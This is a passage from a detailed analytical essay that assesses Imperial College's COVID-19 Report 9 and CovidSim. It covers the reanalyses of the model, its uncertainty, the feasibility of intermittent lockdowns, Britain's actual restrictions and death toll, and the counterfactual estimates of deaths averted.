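The Edinburgh result depends on the government lifting the restrictions after a few months and never bringing them back. Matt Keeling, an epidemic modeller at Warwick University, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, saying that the finding was really about the size of an uncontrolled second wave and that the press release had left the condition out. Mark Woolhouse called the scenario "probably unrealistic", since Britain was already reimposing measures when the paper appeared in October 2020. Intermittent suppression does not meet the condition, because schools close again whenever cases climb. The result would apply to it only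 if a government abandoned the policy without a vaccine.

Woolhouse nevertheless concluded from the paper that a lockdown "solves an immediate crisis without providing a long-term solution". Paul McKeigue, a genetic epidemiologist at Edinburgh, went further, saying that, without a vaccine, lockdowns would prevent only the deaths caused by overloaded hospitals. That is too strong, because a government could follow a lockdown with mitigation, and in the model the best mitigation package halves deaths even though the calculation ignores overloading. Keeling, like Ferguson, doubted that a country could shield the over-70s as well as that package assumes.

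Imperial's spokesperson welcomed the paper as "further independent confirmation" that the March modelling was robust and reproducible, and did not comment on the finding about schools. The confirmation was only partly independent, because the Edinburgh group had used Imperial's program and input files and taken advice from Ferguson. Ackland recalls that others judged his group's work "not independent" because the group had corresponded with Imperial. Keeling asked whether the researchers had examined the model's assumptions or simply rerun the code.

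In a letter to the BMJ titled *The paper does not acknowledge the limitations of the Imperial model*, Broadbent (2020) complained that the model could not simulate South Korea's approach of finding and isolating contacts. By then Imperial had added testing and contact tracing to the program, but the Edinburgh paper reran the March scenarios, which included neither.

Rice and colleagues also wrote that CovidSim would have produced a good forecast if the team had started with an R0 of about 3.5. Rice's group already knew the recorded deaths up to June, and to match them it had to raise R0 to between 3.0 and 3.5 and start the epidemic earlier. They acknowledge that changing other inputs could also have fitted the data. This shows that the program can describe the first wave in hindsight, which is a much weaker result than forecasting it.

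They did not rerun the two-year policy, so their evidence on its death figures is indirect. If the best-fitting R0 is right, the report's death tolls for intermittent suppression are too low for the restrictions it assumed. The manuscript also includes a rough estimate that, without a vaccine and with a similar response each time, up to ten waves might follow, but this estimate is not in the published paper.

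### What happens when the inputs vary

Report 9 estimated deaths under intermittent suppression for several triggers and values of R0, but held CovidSim's other inputs fixed. Its range of 5,600 to 48,000 deaths with all four restrictions therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about the inputs. Coveney's team, whose first author was Wouter Edeling of the Dutch research institute CWI, set out to measure that uncertainty. The Royal Society had commissioned the work as part of a programme to check pandemic models.

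The model has too many inputs to test every combination of values. Trying just two values for each of 60 inputs would take more than a billion billion runs. CWI (2021) describes how the researchers reduced the problem. They identified 60 of the 940 inputs as potentially important, partly on the Imperial team's advice, then used exploratory runs to find 19 that had a large effect on deaths. They chose a plausible range for each of the 19 from data or expert opinion, and treated every value within it as equally likely. An adaptive method concentrated the runs on the inputs that changed the result most.

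They did this for two versions of intermittent suppression, using 3,000 runs for each on a supercomputer in Poland. Both versions included all four restrictions. The stricter one had an R0 of 2.4, with restrictions starting at 60 weekly intensive care cases and stopping at 15. The looser one had an R0 of 2.6, with restrictions starting at 400 cases and stopping at 300.

Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths for the stricter version. The new runs averaged around 15,000, with more than 40,000 possible, according to Nature's *What COVID forecasters can learn from climate models* (2020), which reported on an early version of the study. The original prediction was roughly at the lower edge of the band that contained the middle 68% of outcomes. About 16% of outcomes lie below such a band, so on these input ranges deaths had about a five-in-six chance of exceeding Report 9's figure.

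The distribution also had a long tail, with unlikely outcomes five to six times as high as the published number. One probable reason is that some combinations of inputs leave R above 1 even during closures, so cases keep rising with every restriction already in place. When closures do push R below 1, making them stricter or looser changes the death toll only moderately, because the government can wait for cases to fall. Errors that make closures less effective therefore add far more deaths than errors in the other direction remove.

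Edeling and Coveney's team measured how much the program magnified uncertainty by comparing the spread of its inputs with the spread of its results. They divided each standard deviation by the average to get a percentage that does not depend on the units. The inputs varied by about 20% on average. Predicted deaths varied by 61% in the stricter version, about three times as much, and by 39% in the looser one, about twice as much. The team described the threefold increase as magnifying uncertainty by up to 300%.

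Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the stricter version and two thirds in the looser one:

- the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious;
- how far social distancing reduces contacts in the wider community;
- the delay before a person with symptoms isolates.

The latent period mattered mainly in the first weeks, when it determined how fast the epidemic grew. The other two parameters describe how people behave, which a government can influence but laboratory work on the virus cannot determine. Report 9's value for distancing was only a judgement.

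In the stricter version, simulated deaths fell clearly below those the United Kingdom recorded, and the looser version fitted better but still not well. Both simulated epidemics started too slowly, which agrees with the Edinburgh finding that the virus had arrived earlier than Report 9 assumed. Britain followed neither policy and locked down a week later than the simulations assumed, so this is not a clean test of the program. The poor fit does mean that the spread from the 19 inputs is too narrow to serve as a full margin of error. The calculation of that spread held R0 and the triggers fixed, and it could not allow for anything missing from CovidSim's structure, such as care homes.

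Coveney told Nature that the Imperial team "ran the simulation correctly" but failed to draw a range of probabilities from it. Ferguson accepted most of his points and replied that "we just weren't in a position to do that in March". The team had since begun to produce ranges, and for the November lockdown in England it used a simpler model that it could run several times a week. Ferguson said measuring all the uncertainty is much easier with a model that needs less computing. Tim Palmer, who pioneered running many simulations at once in weather forecasting, argued instead that the most reliable projections need the most powerful computers.

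Coveney would not comment on whether error bars would have changed the decision. Five or six times 8,700 is about 50,000 deaths, a fifth of what the best mitigation package predicted and a tenth of the toll with no measures. Even at that level, suppression would lead to fewer deaths than mitigation, and mitigation to fewer than no measures, as long as R0 is near 2.4. Comparisons between triggers are also more reliable than the individual figures, because an error about distancing would raise deaths at every trigger. But a minister who read "8,700" had no way of knowing that 15,000 was a better central guess and 40,000 a real possibility. SPI-M-O's cautious wording about alternating restrictions, from the same day, matched the evidence better than a prediction given to two significant figures.

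The predictions of bed demand needed error bars even more than the predictions of deaths did, because hospitals have a fixed capacity. A single run may put peak demand well under 5,000 intensive care beds when a fair share of equally plausible runs would exceed that number.

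## Could a country have switched restrictions on and off for two years?

Ferguson and colleagues called suppression the only viable strategy but doubted that it would last, because nobody had ever tried such disruptive measures for so long. Ferguson had been more doubtful a few weeks earlier. On 21 February 2020 he emailed Whitty and Vallance to warn that Britain risked being "bounced" into copying northern Italy's stay-at-home order, which he then thought unsustainable.

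Report 9's example of intermittent suppression involved about eight closures in two years. The public would have had to accept each closure, and ministers would have had to order it on time. Some critics also thought the cycle pointless, because a country that had suppressed the virus once could use contact tracing to stop it coming back.

### Would people keep complying?

In CovidSim, people comply as well in the eighth closure as in the first, but a small loss of effect each time could have made later closures fail. R values of 1.6 between closures and 0.8 during them roughly reproduce the simulation, so the first closure halves R. If each later closure's reduction in R were 5% smaller than the one before, R would stay just above 1 during the seventh, and infections would keep rising despite the closure.

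Stricter rules would not necessarily have helped. Ferguson told the Inquiry that a demanding measure that people follow badly can achieve less than a milder one they accept.

The best survey evidence comes from early in the first lockdown, when Jarvis and colleagues asked people in Britain whom they had met and found that daily contacts had fallen by 73%. *Dynamic interventions to control COVID-19 pandemic* (Chowdhury, Heng and colleagues, 2020) cites their estimate that a fall of that size would take R from 2.6 to 0.62, with a range of 0.37 to 0.89. People therefore complied at first at least as well as the Imperial team had assumed, though with a stricter policy. The survey can't show whether they would have complied as well with an eighth closure, and it was taken when fear of the virus was probably near its height.

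The later lockdowns are weaker evidence, because they show only what happened to infections. England got R below 1 again in November 2020, with schools open. Rinaldi, Menon and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiological model based periodic intervention policies for COVID-19 mitigation*, fitted a model to British hospital data and found that the January 2021 lockdown did the same, although the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading by then. Immunity and the first vaccinations helped a little. On this evidence, people complied well enough to bring R below 1 three times within a year, which is better than many had feared. But vaccination had begun by the third lockdown, so people could expect restrictions to end, whereas a government in the middle of Report 9's cycle might not have been able to give an end date.

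Repeated school closures would also have kept some hospital staff at home with their children. Report 9 warned of this risk, but the team left it out of its figures for intensive care.

### Would governments act in time?

Intensive care cases overshoot the trigger because restrictions take two to three weeks to show in hospital numbers. At an R of 1.6 between closures, infections grow 2.8-fold in two weeks and 4.6-fold in three. With an R0 of 2.8, R between closures would be closer to 1.9, and infections would grow 3.9-fold in two weeks and 7.6-fold in three.

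The simulation already includes this overshoot, so the delay alone does not undermine its death figures. The delay does force the government to impose restrictions very early. With a trigger of 100 new intensive care cases a week and ten-day stays, ministers would have had to close every school in the country when COVID-19 patients occupied only about 140 of a possible 5,000 beds.

In CovidSim, closures begin as soon as the weekly count passes the trigger, with no delay for political debate. In reality, each week of argument in the cabinet would increase the number of infections by about two thirds at an R of 1.6, and nearly double it at 1.9. Hospital admissions and deaths in the wave that followed would grow in proportion.

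The first British lockdown casts doubt on whether a government would have imposed restrictions when the model required, since the stay-at-home order came only after weekly intensive care cases had passed the highest trigger the Imperial team tested.

Evidence from the following winter is more mixed. *Modelling intensive care unit capacity under different epidemiological scenarios* (McCabe, Kont and colleagues, 2021), by an Imperial group that included Ferguson, simulated lockdowns of two to six weeks in France, Germany and Italy. Each lockdown began when COVID-19 patients needed a set share of the country's normal intensive care beds, from a fifth to a half. The paper notes that real governments do not follow an exact threshold, but when it compared the simulations with what had happened by the end of December 2020, actual demand for intensive care lay within the simulated range in all three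 countries. Germany locked down nationally in mid-December, when the lowest trigger would have started a lockdown, and France locked down earlier than the highest trigger would have required.

Governments do shut things down when intensive care fills up, though not at a level fixed in advance. I doubt any cabinet would have bound itself to Report 9's rule, but several countries acted roughly as a loose version of it would have required.

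### The other on-off schemes of 2020

Report 9 was one of several proposals of this kind. Slightly earlier, on 11 March 2020, John Edmunds's group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine presented its analysis of repeated lockdowns to government advisers. In the published version, Davies and colleagues kept milder measures in force throughout. People over 70 and others at high risk avoided most contacts, about 30% of workers worked from home, and leisure contacts fell by 75%. Lockdowns were added to these measures and cut all contacts outside the home by 90%. A lockdown began when the number of intensive care beds needed for COVID-19 patients reached a set threshold of 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000, and it ended when demand fell back below that threshold.

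With the lowest trigger, lockdowns in the model were in force 69% of the time up to the end of 2021 and 50,000 people died. Peak demand reached 4,900 beds, nearly five times the trigger and slightly more than the 4,562 beds the team counted in the UK. With the highest trigger, lockdowns were in force 33% of the time. Lockdowns that late still lowered peak demand from 29,000 beds to 12,000, but 120,000 people died, the same number as with the milder measures alone, before counting deaths from a lack of beds.

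I think the London School's death tolls are higher than Imperial's mainly because its triggers are higher. If each patient stays ten days, a trigger of 1,000 occupied beds corresponds to about 700 admissions a week, well above Report 9's top trigger of 400. The London School also used a higher R0, 2.7 on average. Its published ranges are very wide. For the lowest trigger, they run from 9,300 to 160,000 deaths and from 13% to 88% of the time in lockdown.

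Stephen Kissler and colleagues at Harvard published a similar proposal for the United States in *Science*. According to *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, an article critical of lockdowns, they thought that restrictions might be necessary up to 75% of the time and might continue after July 2022. They took no position on whether this was advisable, given the economic burden. *Optimal strategies for COVID-19 prevention from global evidence achieved through social distancing* summarises an American preprint which found that more intensive care beds would shorten the epidemic. With more beds, a country can let more people catch the virus at once, so immunity builds faster.

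Chowdhury and colleagues modelled restrictions that followed a fixed calendar instead of a trigger, alternating 50 days of restrictions with 30 days of relaxation over 18 months in 16 countries, from Australia to Uganda. They projected about 132,000 deaths across all 16 countries if the restrictions brought R down to 0.5, and 3.5 million if they brought it down only to 0.8, compared with 7.8 million with no intervention.

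The gap is so wide because a fixed schedule doesn't adjust when a closure works badly. In the researchers' equations, if R returns to 2.2 in each break, infections grow about 50-fold over 30 open days. Fifty closed days at an R of 0.5 reduce them by a factor of about 45, so each cycle nearly cancels out. At an R of 0.8, the same closure reduces them only by a factor of four, and infections grow about 13-fold per cycle until immunity slows them. Under a trigger rule, the government would have kept restrictions in place for longer. This supports Report 9's claim that triggers work better under uncertainty than measures of fixed length.

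Members of the Imperial team then applied the idea worldwide in *The impact of COVID-19 and strategies for mitigation and suppression* (Walker, Whittaker and colleagues, 2020). They simulated 30-day lockdowns, each starting when new intensive care cases reached a set rate, and assumed an R0 of 3.0 and a 75% cut in contacts during lockdown. To keep demand under half of intensive care capacity, a typical high-income country would spend 66% of the next 18 months in lockdown and a typical low-income country 77%. Poorer countries have fewer beds, so they would have to lock down at a lower level of infection and would build up less immunity.

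Walker and colleagues also noted that lockdown might not bring R below 1 where many people work informally, and that poorer governments can do less to support people who lose their income.

| Scheme | What starts and ends a closure | Share of time closed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson and colleagues, all four restrictions, R0 of 2.4 | Starts at 60–400 new intensive care cases a week, ends at a quarter of that | 71–78% of two years | 8,700–39,000 (Great Britain) |
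| Davies and colleagues | Starts and ends at 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 intensive care beds | 69%, 56% or 33%, to the end of 2021 | 50,000, 76,000 or 120,000 (UK) |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, R of 0.5 in closures | 50 days closed, 30 open | 63% of 18 months | 132,000 (16 countries) |
| Walker and colleagues | Starts at a set rate of intensive care cases, lasts 30 days | 66% (high-income) or 77% (low-income) of 18 months | Varies with the trigger |

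Most of these schemes keep a country closed for about two thirds of the time or more. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models share the same basic arithmetic and similar guesses about R. The London School's higher triggers are the exception. They allow more time open but lead to tens of thousands of deaths.

### Could contact tracing have ended the cycle?

The day after Report 9 came out, Shen, Taleb and Bar-Yam (2020) argued in *Review of Ferguson et al "Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions..."* that switching restrictions on and off was unnecessary. They agreed that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals and that suppression was essential, but disputed the prediction that infections would rebound each time restrictions ended.

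They argued that a lockdown makes cases fall exponentially. After a few weeks, health workers would have found almost everyone who was infectious and isolated their contacts before they developed symptoms. Testing and tracing could then stop the small outbreaks that remained, so the country could reopen without a new wave. They pointed to China, which had reported one new case the day before, not counting travellers in quarantine. They also wanted boundaries between regions, so that areas without infections could reopen first.

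In Report 9's simulation, the epidemic grows at the same rate after a lockdown as before it, apart from the effect of immunity and of isolating the sick and their households. Shen and colleagues called this a structural mistake, because a country with 100 cases on the way down may have tests and tracers that it lacked on the way up. I think they were right. Under the formula for the share of time in closure, if tracing lowers R between closures from 1.6 to 1.2, the share falls from 75% to 50%. If tracing gets R below 1, the country does not need to close again.

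Ferguson and colleagues wrote that as case numbers fell, it would become more feasible to copy South Korea's intensive testing, tracing and quarantine, and that phone apps might help if governments could settle the privacy concerns. But they raised this only in the discussion and did not simulate tracing, so their estimate that distancing would be in force at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived does not account for tracing. By June 2020, Walker and colleagues were writing that a second peak was "not inevitable" if countries used the time to build up testing and tracing.

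It is harder to say whether Britain could have done it. How long a lockdown must last depends on how far it lowers R and how many people are infected when it starts. If 100,000 people a day are catching the virus and tracers can cope with 100 a day, cutting infections to that level takes around 15 weeks at an R of 0.65, about what Britain achieved in spring 2020. At 0.8 it takes 29 weeks. Ending transmission takes much longer. Chowdhury and colleagues, starting from the smaller epidemics of 1 April 2020, found that most of the countries they modelled would have no new cases after three months of uninterrupted suppression at an R of 0.5, or six and a half months at 0.8. Shen and colleagues' "few weeks" suits a country that acts early and severely, which Britain had already failed to do.

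Tracers also have to find people who feel well. Contact tracing and isolation had ended the epidemics of SARS and Ebola, but many people with COVID-19 have no symptoms, or pass on the virus before they have any. In *A modelling study highlights the power of detecting and isolating asymptomatic*, Mayorga, García Samartino and colleagues (2020) modelled the effect of finding and isolating such people in the Argentine province of Mendoza. They used Report 9's on-off rule, which started suppression when COVID-19 patients filled 50% of the intensive care beds set aside for them and stopped it at 30%. In their model, the province needed no full lockdown if health workers could find and isolate 45% of infected people without symptoms. The researchers called that an ideal assumption, and it would have been one in Britain too. In early February 2020 SAGE noted that countries outside China were perhaps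 detecting one case in four, an estimate Ferguson now considers highly optimistic.

The same study suggests that regional boundaries alone may not be enough. Cutting travel between two districts by 90% delayed the virus's arrival in the second by 17 days at an R0 of 4 and by 42 days at an R0 of 2. Without other measures, the second district's epidemic eventually caught up with the first's.

The review by Shen and colleagues wrongly described CovidSim as a compartmental model that ignored superspreading, in which a few people cause most infections. CovidSim tracks individuals, whose infectiousness varies widely. The reviewers' complaint that the Imperial team dismissed bans on mass gatherings in Report 9 is stronger, because the team judged gatherings by the time people spend at them, and one carrier in a crowd can infect dozens. Researchers at the London School also counted contacts and found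 that bans would have little effect, because spectators at British sports events would make about 375 million contacts a year, compared with 269 billion elsewhere.

### What Britain actually did

Britain never adopted intermittent suppression as a policy, but England went in and out of lockdown three times. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), all four UK governments paid too little attention to the risk of another surge in infections, which Report 9's rule was designed to handle.

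| Period | Main rules in England | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March – 13 May 2020 | First lockdown; schools closed to most pupils | 7 weeks |
| 13 May – 14 October 2020 | Gradual reopening, then new limits on gatherings and local restrictions | 22 weeks |
| 14 October – 5 November 2020 | Three tiers of local restrictions | 3 weeks |
| 5 November – 2 December 2020 | Second lockdown; schools open | 4 weeks |
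| 2 December 2020 – 5 January 2021 | Tiers again, with a stay-at-home tier from 20 December | 5 weeks |
| 5 January – 29 March 2021 | Third lockdown; schools closed to most pupils until 8 March | 12 weeks |
| 29 March – 19 July 2021 | Lifting of restrictions in stages | 16 weeks |

How closely this resembles the simulated cycle depends on which restrictions count as "on". The three lockdowns lasted 23 weeks in total, or 22% of the two years from March 2020. Some legal limit on gatherings was in force for 69 weeks without a break, or 66% of the time, which is close to the two thirds in Report 9's simulation. The simulation's general distancing was milder than a stay-at-home order but much stricter than the rules of August 2020, so the fair figure is somewhere between 22% and 66%.

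The simulation differs most clearly from what happened in England on school closures. With all four restrictions and an R0 of 2.4, schools in the simulation close for 71% to 78% of the two years. In England they were closed to most pupils for about 17 weeks before the summer holidays of 2020 and nine weeks in early 2021, roughly a quarter of a two-year period.

The gap between the first two lockdowns was also far longer than in the simulation, at 25 weeks instead of about a month. If R had gone back to 1.6 in May 2020, infections would have multiplied more than 300,000-fold by November. R must have stayed much closer to 1 for most of that time. People were still meeting less, many worked from home, and the season probably helped. The British record therefore looks more like the London School's scheme, which kept milder measures in place throughout, than like Imperial's. Walker and colleagues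 had also found in simulations that keeping some distancing between lockdowns reduces the time a country must spend in them.

The local tiers tested Report 9's suggestion that regional triggers would be slightly more efficient than national ones because local epidemics do not peak together. In England, the October tiers lowered R but did not stop infections rising, according to Rinaldi and colleagues. Hallett found that Scotland used strict local measures quickly enough to avoid a nationwide lockdown that autumn, as reported in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. She thought failed local restrictions and hasty relaxation probably explained why Wales had the highest age-standardised death rate of the four nations between August and December. Local restrictions can evidently work, but how quickly they are imposed matters more than how they are targeted geographically.

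England was slow to impose restrictions in autumn 2020. The Inquiry concluded that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the November lockdown or made it unnecessary (Hello Rayo's *Response from all four UK governments was 'too little, too late'*). England also ended the November lockdown on a date set in advance, whereas under Report 9's rule closures end only when intensive care cases have fallen to a quarter of the trigger. Four weeks at an R of 0.8 cut infections by about 60%, so even a well-timed lockdown of that length would end before cases had fallen far enough. In December the government relaxed restrictions for the festive period, R rose well above 1, and on 18 January 2021 British hospitals had 39,254 COVID-19 patients.

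Report 9 predicted a peak of at most 5,600 intensive care beds with all four restrictions. On the report's assumptions about length of stay, that means about 19,000 hospital patients in all, half of Britain's actual peak.

Rinaldi and colleagues simulated an automatic rule that chose one of six levels of restriction every two weeks, from simple advice to full lockdown, to keep hospital patients below 20,000. From October 2020 to June 2021, the rule would have imposed a national lockdown from November to February, with at most a brief easing in December, followed by an earlier reopening than actually happened. Hospital numbers would have been 58% lower on average per month. When the rule was reviewed every three weeks, the simulated numbers went slightly over the limit.

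This is good evidence that following a rule would have beaten what the government did, though the size of the gain is doubtful. The researchers tested the rule on the same months they had used to estimate the model's inputs, and the model has no age groups or regions. They also assumed that each level of restriction would work equally well whenever the rule called for it.

Contact tracing did not end the cycle of restrictions. The UK's test, trace and isolate programmes had a total budget of £37 billion, and the Inquiry heard in 2025 about their inadequacies, including how little weight officials had given to spread by people without symptoms (Garden Court North Chambers' *Module 7 hears asymptomatic spread of Covid not taken seriously enough* (2025)). England needed two more national lockdowns while its programme was running. Tracing may still have lowered R somewhat between them, but it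 fell far short of what Shen and colleagues described. It also started in bad conditions, because the government began to reopen England after seven weeks, when there were still far more infections than tracers could follow. The other three nations reopened more gradually that summer, which the Inquiry thought reduced their chance of needing another lockdown (Hello Rayo).

Vaccines ended the cycle of restrictions. Report 9 had estimated that it would take 18 months or more to have enough vaccine for the whole population. The first vaccinations took place on 8 December 2020, less than nine months after the report. The four nations gave about 132 million doses during 2021, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*. England lifted most of its remaining legal limits on 19 July 2021, 16 months after the first lockdown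 began. Infections were rising again by then, but vaccination had weakened the link between infections and hospital admissions. The report's estimate was therefore a little pessimistic. Britain never had to attempt the last eight months of the two-year policy, and nobody knows whether the public would have put up with them.

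## How did the predictions compare with the deaths that followed?

The British death toll was far above anything Ferguson's team predicted for intermittent suppression. Doctors wrote COVID-19 on the death certificates of about 185,000 people who died in the United Kingdom in the two years from mid-March 2020.

| Period | UK deaths with COVID-19 on the certificate (rounded) |
|---|---|
| March to August 2020 (first wave) | 57,000 |
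| September 2020 to May 2021 (second wave, including Alpha) | 95,000 |
| June 2021 to mid-March 2022 (Delta and Omicron) | 33,000 |

Excess deaths, which do not depend on who got a test, were somewhat lower than the number of deaths certified as COVID-19. Ferguson writes that the United Kingdom lost a smaller share of its population in the first two years of the pandemic than the 0.25% that Bulgaria lost in the last two months of 2020. In a population of 67 million, that means fewer than about 170,000 excess deaths. Excess deaths were higher than certified deaths in the first wave, because many people died untested, but lower in the second winter, partly because influenza had almost vanished.

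Report 9 predicted 5,600 to 48,000 deaths over two years with all four restrictions, and 44,000 to 120,000 with schools open. The actual toll was nearly four times the top of the first range and one and a half times the top of the second. Deaths passed the top of the first range in less than two years. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) gives 45,130 deaths for England alone by 1 June 2020, ten weeks after the lockdown began.

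### Why the toll was so much higher

Report 9 simulated a rule that no British government followed, so a large gap between predicted and actual deaths does not refute the simulation. But a minister reading the report needed to know whether Britain could still achieve the low death tolls it predicted, and for the most part Britain could not.

Weekly intensive care cases had passed 400, Report 9's highest trigger, by 22 March. If they were doubling every four days, they passed 200 around 18 March, 100 around 14 March and 60 around 11 March. So when the report came out on 16 March, cases had already passed the triggers that gave its lowest predicted death tolls.

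Britain could not have applied a trigger of 60 or 100 weekly intensive care cases in the first wave, because the first full week of intensive care returns was not available until around 18 March, when the true count was already near 200. Public Health England, then in charge of disease surveillance, wrote to hospitals on 11 March to demand daily returns on COVID-19 patients, and the modellers saw the first of them on 16 March. The detailed case list of 11 March had 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. Ten days later, when nearly every hospital was reporting, there were 2,156 COVID-19 patients in hospital. Ferguson estimates that the earlier data missed more than 90% of hospital cases and that the epidemic was about two weeks further on than it looked.

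Care homes, which the model left out, account for another part of the gap. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), an Imperial study that Ferguson co-wrote, fitted a later model to deaths, hospital records and antibody surveys in England. It estimated that care homes accounted for 28% of COVID-19 deaths by 1 August 2020. Infection risk among residents kept rising after the lockdown began, and peaked first in London, on 31 March, and last in the East of England, on 20 April. By December about 30% of residents had caught the virus, compared with 6% of people over 80 living elsewhere, and 23% of infected residents died.

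That omission is serious in a model of who dies, but it does not explain the whole difference. Removing 28% of the 48,600 first-wave deaths that Knock and colleagues estimated for England leaves about 35,000. Report 9's central two-year figure for Great Britain, at a trigger of 100, was 13,000.

The late start and the care homes mattered mostly in the first wave. Some 128,000 of the 185,000 deaths came after August 2020. By then infections had fallen low enough to make something like a fresh start possible, and the country had good hospital data and mass testing. On Report 9's figures, a trigger of 60 applied from September would have led to fewer than 10,000 deaths over the following 18 months. The government instead acted late that autumn and reopened on a fixed date, and deaths that resulted from those choices can't be blamed on the simulation.

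Even a government that followed the rule would have had trouble controlling the virus by the winter. Knock and colleagues put R at 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown and 0.88 in the middle of the November one, when schools stayed open. They estimated that without immunity from the first wave, the November figure would have been 1.05. Their range of 0.97 to 1.14 includes 1, so this is uncertain, but the November restrictions seem to have worked partly because so many people had already caught the virus in the spring. A country that had kept its deaths down to 8,700 would have had almost no such immunity, and would have needed to close its schools as well.

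The Alpha variant then emerged, and early estimates of how much more easily it spread varied widely around 50%. A 50% increase would raise an R of 0.68 to 1.02, so repeating the spring 2020 lockdown, the strictest Britain ever had, would only have held infections level in a population without immunity. Past infections and the first vaccinations helped the January 2021 lockdown.

Each explanation for the gap is sound, but together they count against the low predictions more than they excuse them, because by the time Report 9 was published, a government could not have kept deaths in the low thousands by following it. Ferguson accepts that the suppression scenarios underestimated first-wave deaths, and he blames the late start. The predicted range of deaths if schools stayed open, which got much less attention, was closer to what happened. The country kept its schools open to most pupils for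 about three quarters of the two years.

### "Unlikely to exceed about 20,000"

On 25 March 2020, two days after Boris Johnson ordered people to stay at home, Ferguson told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that his team's paper had put the likely toll at no more than about 20,000 deaths if the country kept to what was "effectively a lockdown" (Reason, 2020). He added that the toll could be substantially lower.

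Some outlets took this as a retreat. The Daily Wire wrote that Ferguson was presenting drastically downgraded estimates. Reason correctly answered that 510,000 deaths was the estimate for an epidemic in which nobody does anything, that 20,000 was the estimate for the policy the government had just adopted, and that both had been in the same paper nine days earlier.

Ferguson's figure of around 20,000 deaths was still wrong, and it is much easier to test than the half million because Britain met its condition. The lockdown was stricter than any package in Report 9 and brought R down further than the simulated closures did, yet England alone had more than 40,000 deaths by 1 June. Ferguson should have doubted the figure, given his own results. With all four restrictions and an R0 of 2.4, Report 9 predicted around 20,000 deaths at triggers between 100 and 200. At a trigger of 400, which cases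 had passed three days before he spoke, it predicted 39,000, and more at an R0 of 2.6. He also told MPs, as The Independent reported, that perhaps 5% to 10% of Londoners would be infected within six months. About 13% of the city's adults had antibodies after the first wave.

Neil Ferguson later forecast between 7,000 and 20,000 deaths for the UK under lockdown, according to Science|Business' *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths* (2020). In June he told the Commons Science and Technology Committee that his team had "underestimated how far into the epidemic" the country was. He was right, because by late March several times more people had caught the virus than the team believed, and the stay-at-home order came too late to protect them.

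### Can anyone test the 510,000?

No country let the virus spread while its people carried on as normal, so the predicted half million deaths can't be checked directly against any country's death toll. Ferguson defends the figure as standard practice, because the benefit of acting can only be measured against an estimate of what would happen without action. Both critics and defenders have looked for indirect tests.

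Bulgaria comes closest to an epidemic with few restrictions. Its two waves between November 2020 and May 2021 killed about 0.45% of the population, before Delta and Omicron arrived. The same share of Great Britain's 65 million people would be about 290,000 deaths, more than Report 9 predicted for its best mitigation package. This is good evidence that Britain was in real danger of hundreds of thousands of deaths, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 510,000, because Bulgaria has a poorer health service, excess deaths include some from other causes, Alpha drove the spring wave, and Bulgarians had changed their behaviour.

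Sweden is the critics' favourite example. David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University, writes in UnHerd that the Imperial modellers predicted an unprecedented loss of life there if it refused to lock down, and that it ended up with one of the lowest rates of excess mortality in western Europe. Critics usually say that Imperial predicted 42,000 Swedish deaths. Sweden recorded fewer than 20,000 in the first two years of the pandemic.

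Ferguson rejects this. The figure of 42,000 deaths comes from the team's worldwide study by Walker and colleagues. He says that it was a result for mitigation and that critics have wrongly equated mitigation with what Sweden did. The figures support his first point, since 42,000 deaths among about 10 million people are 0.4% of the population, the same share as the 258,000 deaths in Report 9's best mitigation package for Britain.

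Sweden banned gatherings of more than 50 people, moved secondary schools and universities online, and advised people to work from home and keep their distance. Ferguson's team found that Swedes cut their contacts almost as much as Danes did under compulsory rules. R took longer to fall below 1 in Sweden and did not fall as far, but it did fall below 1, which meets Report 9's definition of suppression. Ferguson contrasts this with Brazil, which had no national lockdown and where R stayed above 1 until the autumn of 2020, when immunity probably helped bring it down.

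The defence works, but if every country whose epidemic starts to shrink early counts as having suppressed it, no country's experience can count against the prediction for mitigation. Report 9's simulation also left out voluntary caution, so a reader in March 2020 would not have guessed that advice and some closures might be enough to bring R below 1. Sweden's experience is weak evidence about whether 510,000 people would have died in a Britain that did nothing, but it does suggest that Britain had more options than the paper's choice between strict packages and a quarter of a million deaths. Ferguson says we will never know whether a more voluntary approach could have suppressed the virus in Britain.

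#### The 3.1 million

In June 2020, Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial estimated in Nature that restrictions had averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) in 11 European countries by early May. Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs* reported this as the number of deaths that lockdowns and school closures "may have prevented".

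The method starts from recorded deaths and works backwards. Given an infection fatality ratio and a delay between infection and death, daily deaths imply how many people caught the virus some weeks earlier, and so how R changed. The model lets R change in steps on the dates when governments acted. It multiplies R0 by a factor for each of six interventions:

R = R0 × exp(−(α₁ + α₂ + … + α₆)).

Five of the six effects (α) are for school closure, self-isolation of the sick, a ban on public events, advice on distancing and lockdown. The sixth is an extra effect for whichever came first. Each α is the same in all 11 countries, apart from an adjustment for each country that is assumed to be small. Because governments acted in different orders and on different dates, comparing countries should show which measures mattered. The deaths averted are the deaths in a run where R falls only through immunity,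 minus the recorded deaths.

Nic Lewis, who had long criticised similar statistical methods in climate science, reran the published code and objected that only government action and a little immunity could lower R in the model. The epidemics began to shrink in all 11 countries, so the model was bound to attribute nearly all of the fall in R to the restrictions, however much of it came from people acting out of fear, warmer weather or differences in susceptibility.

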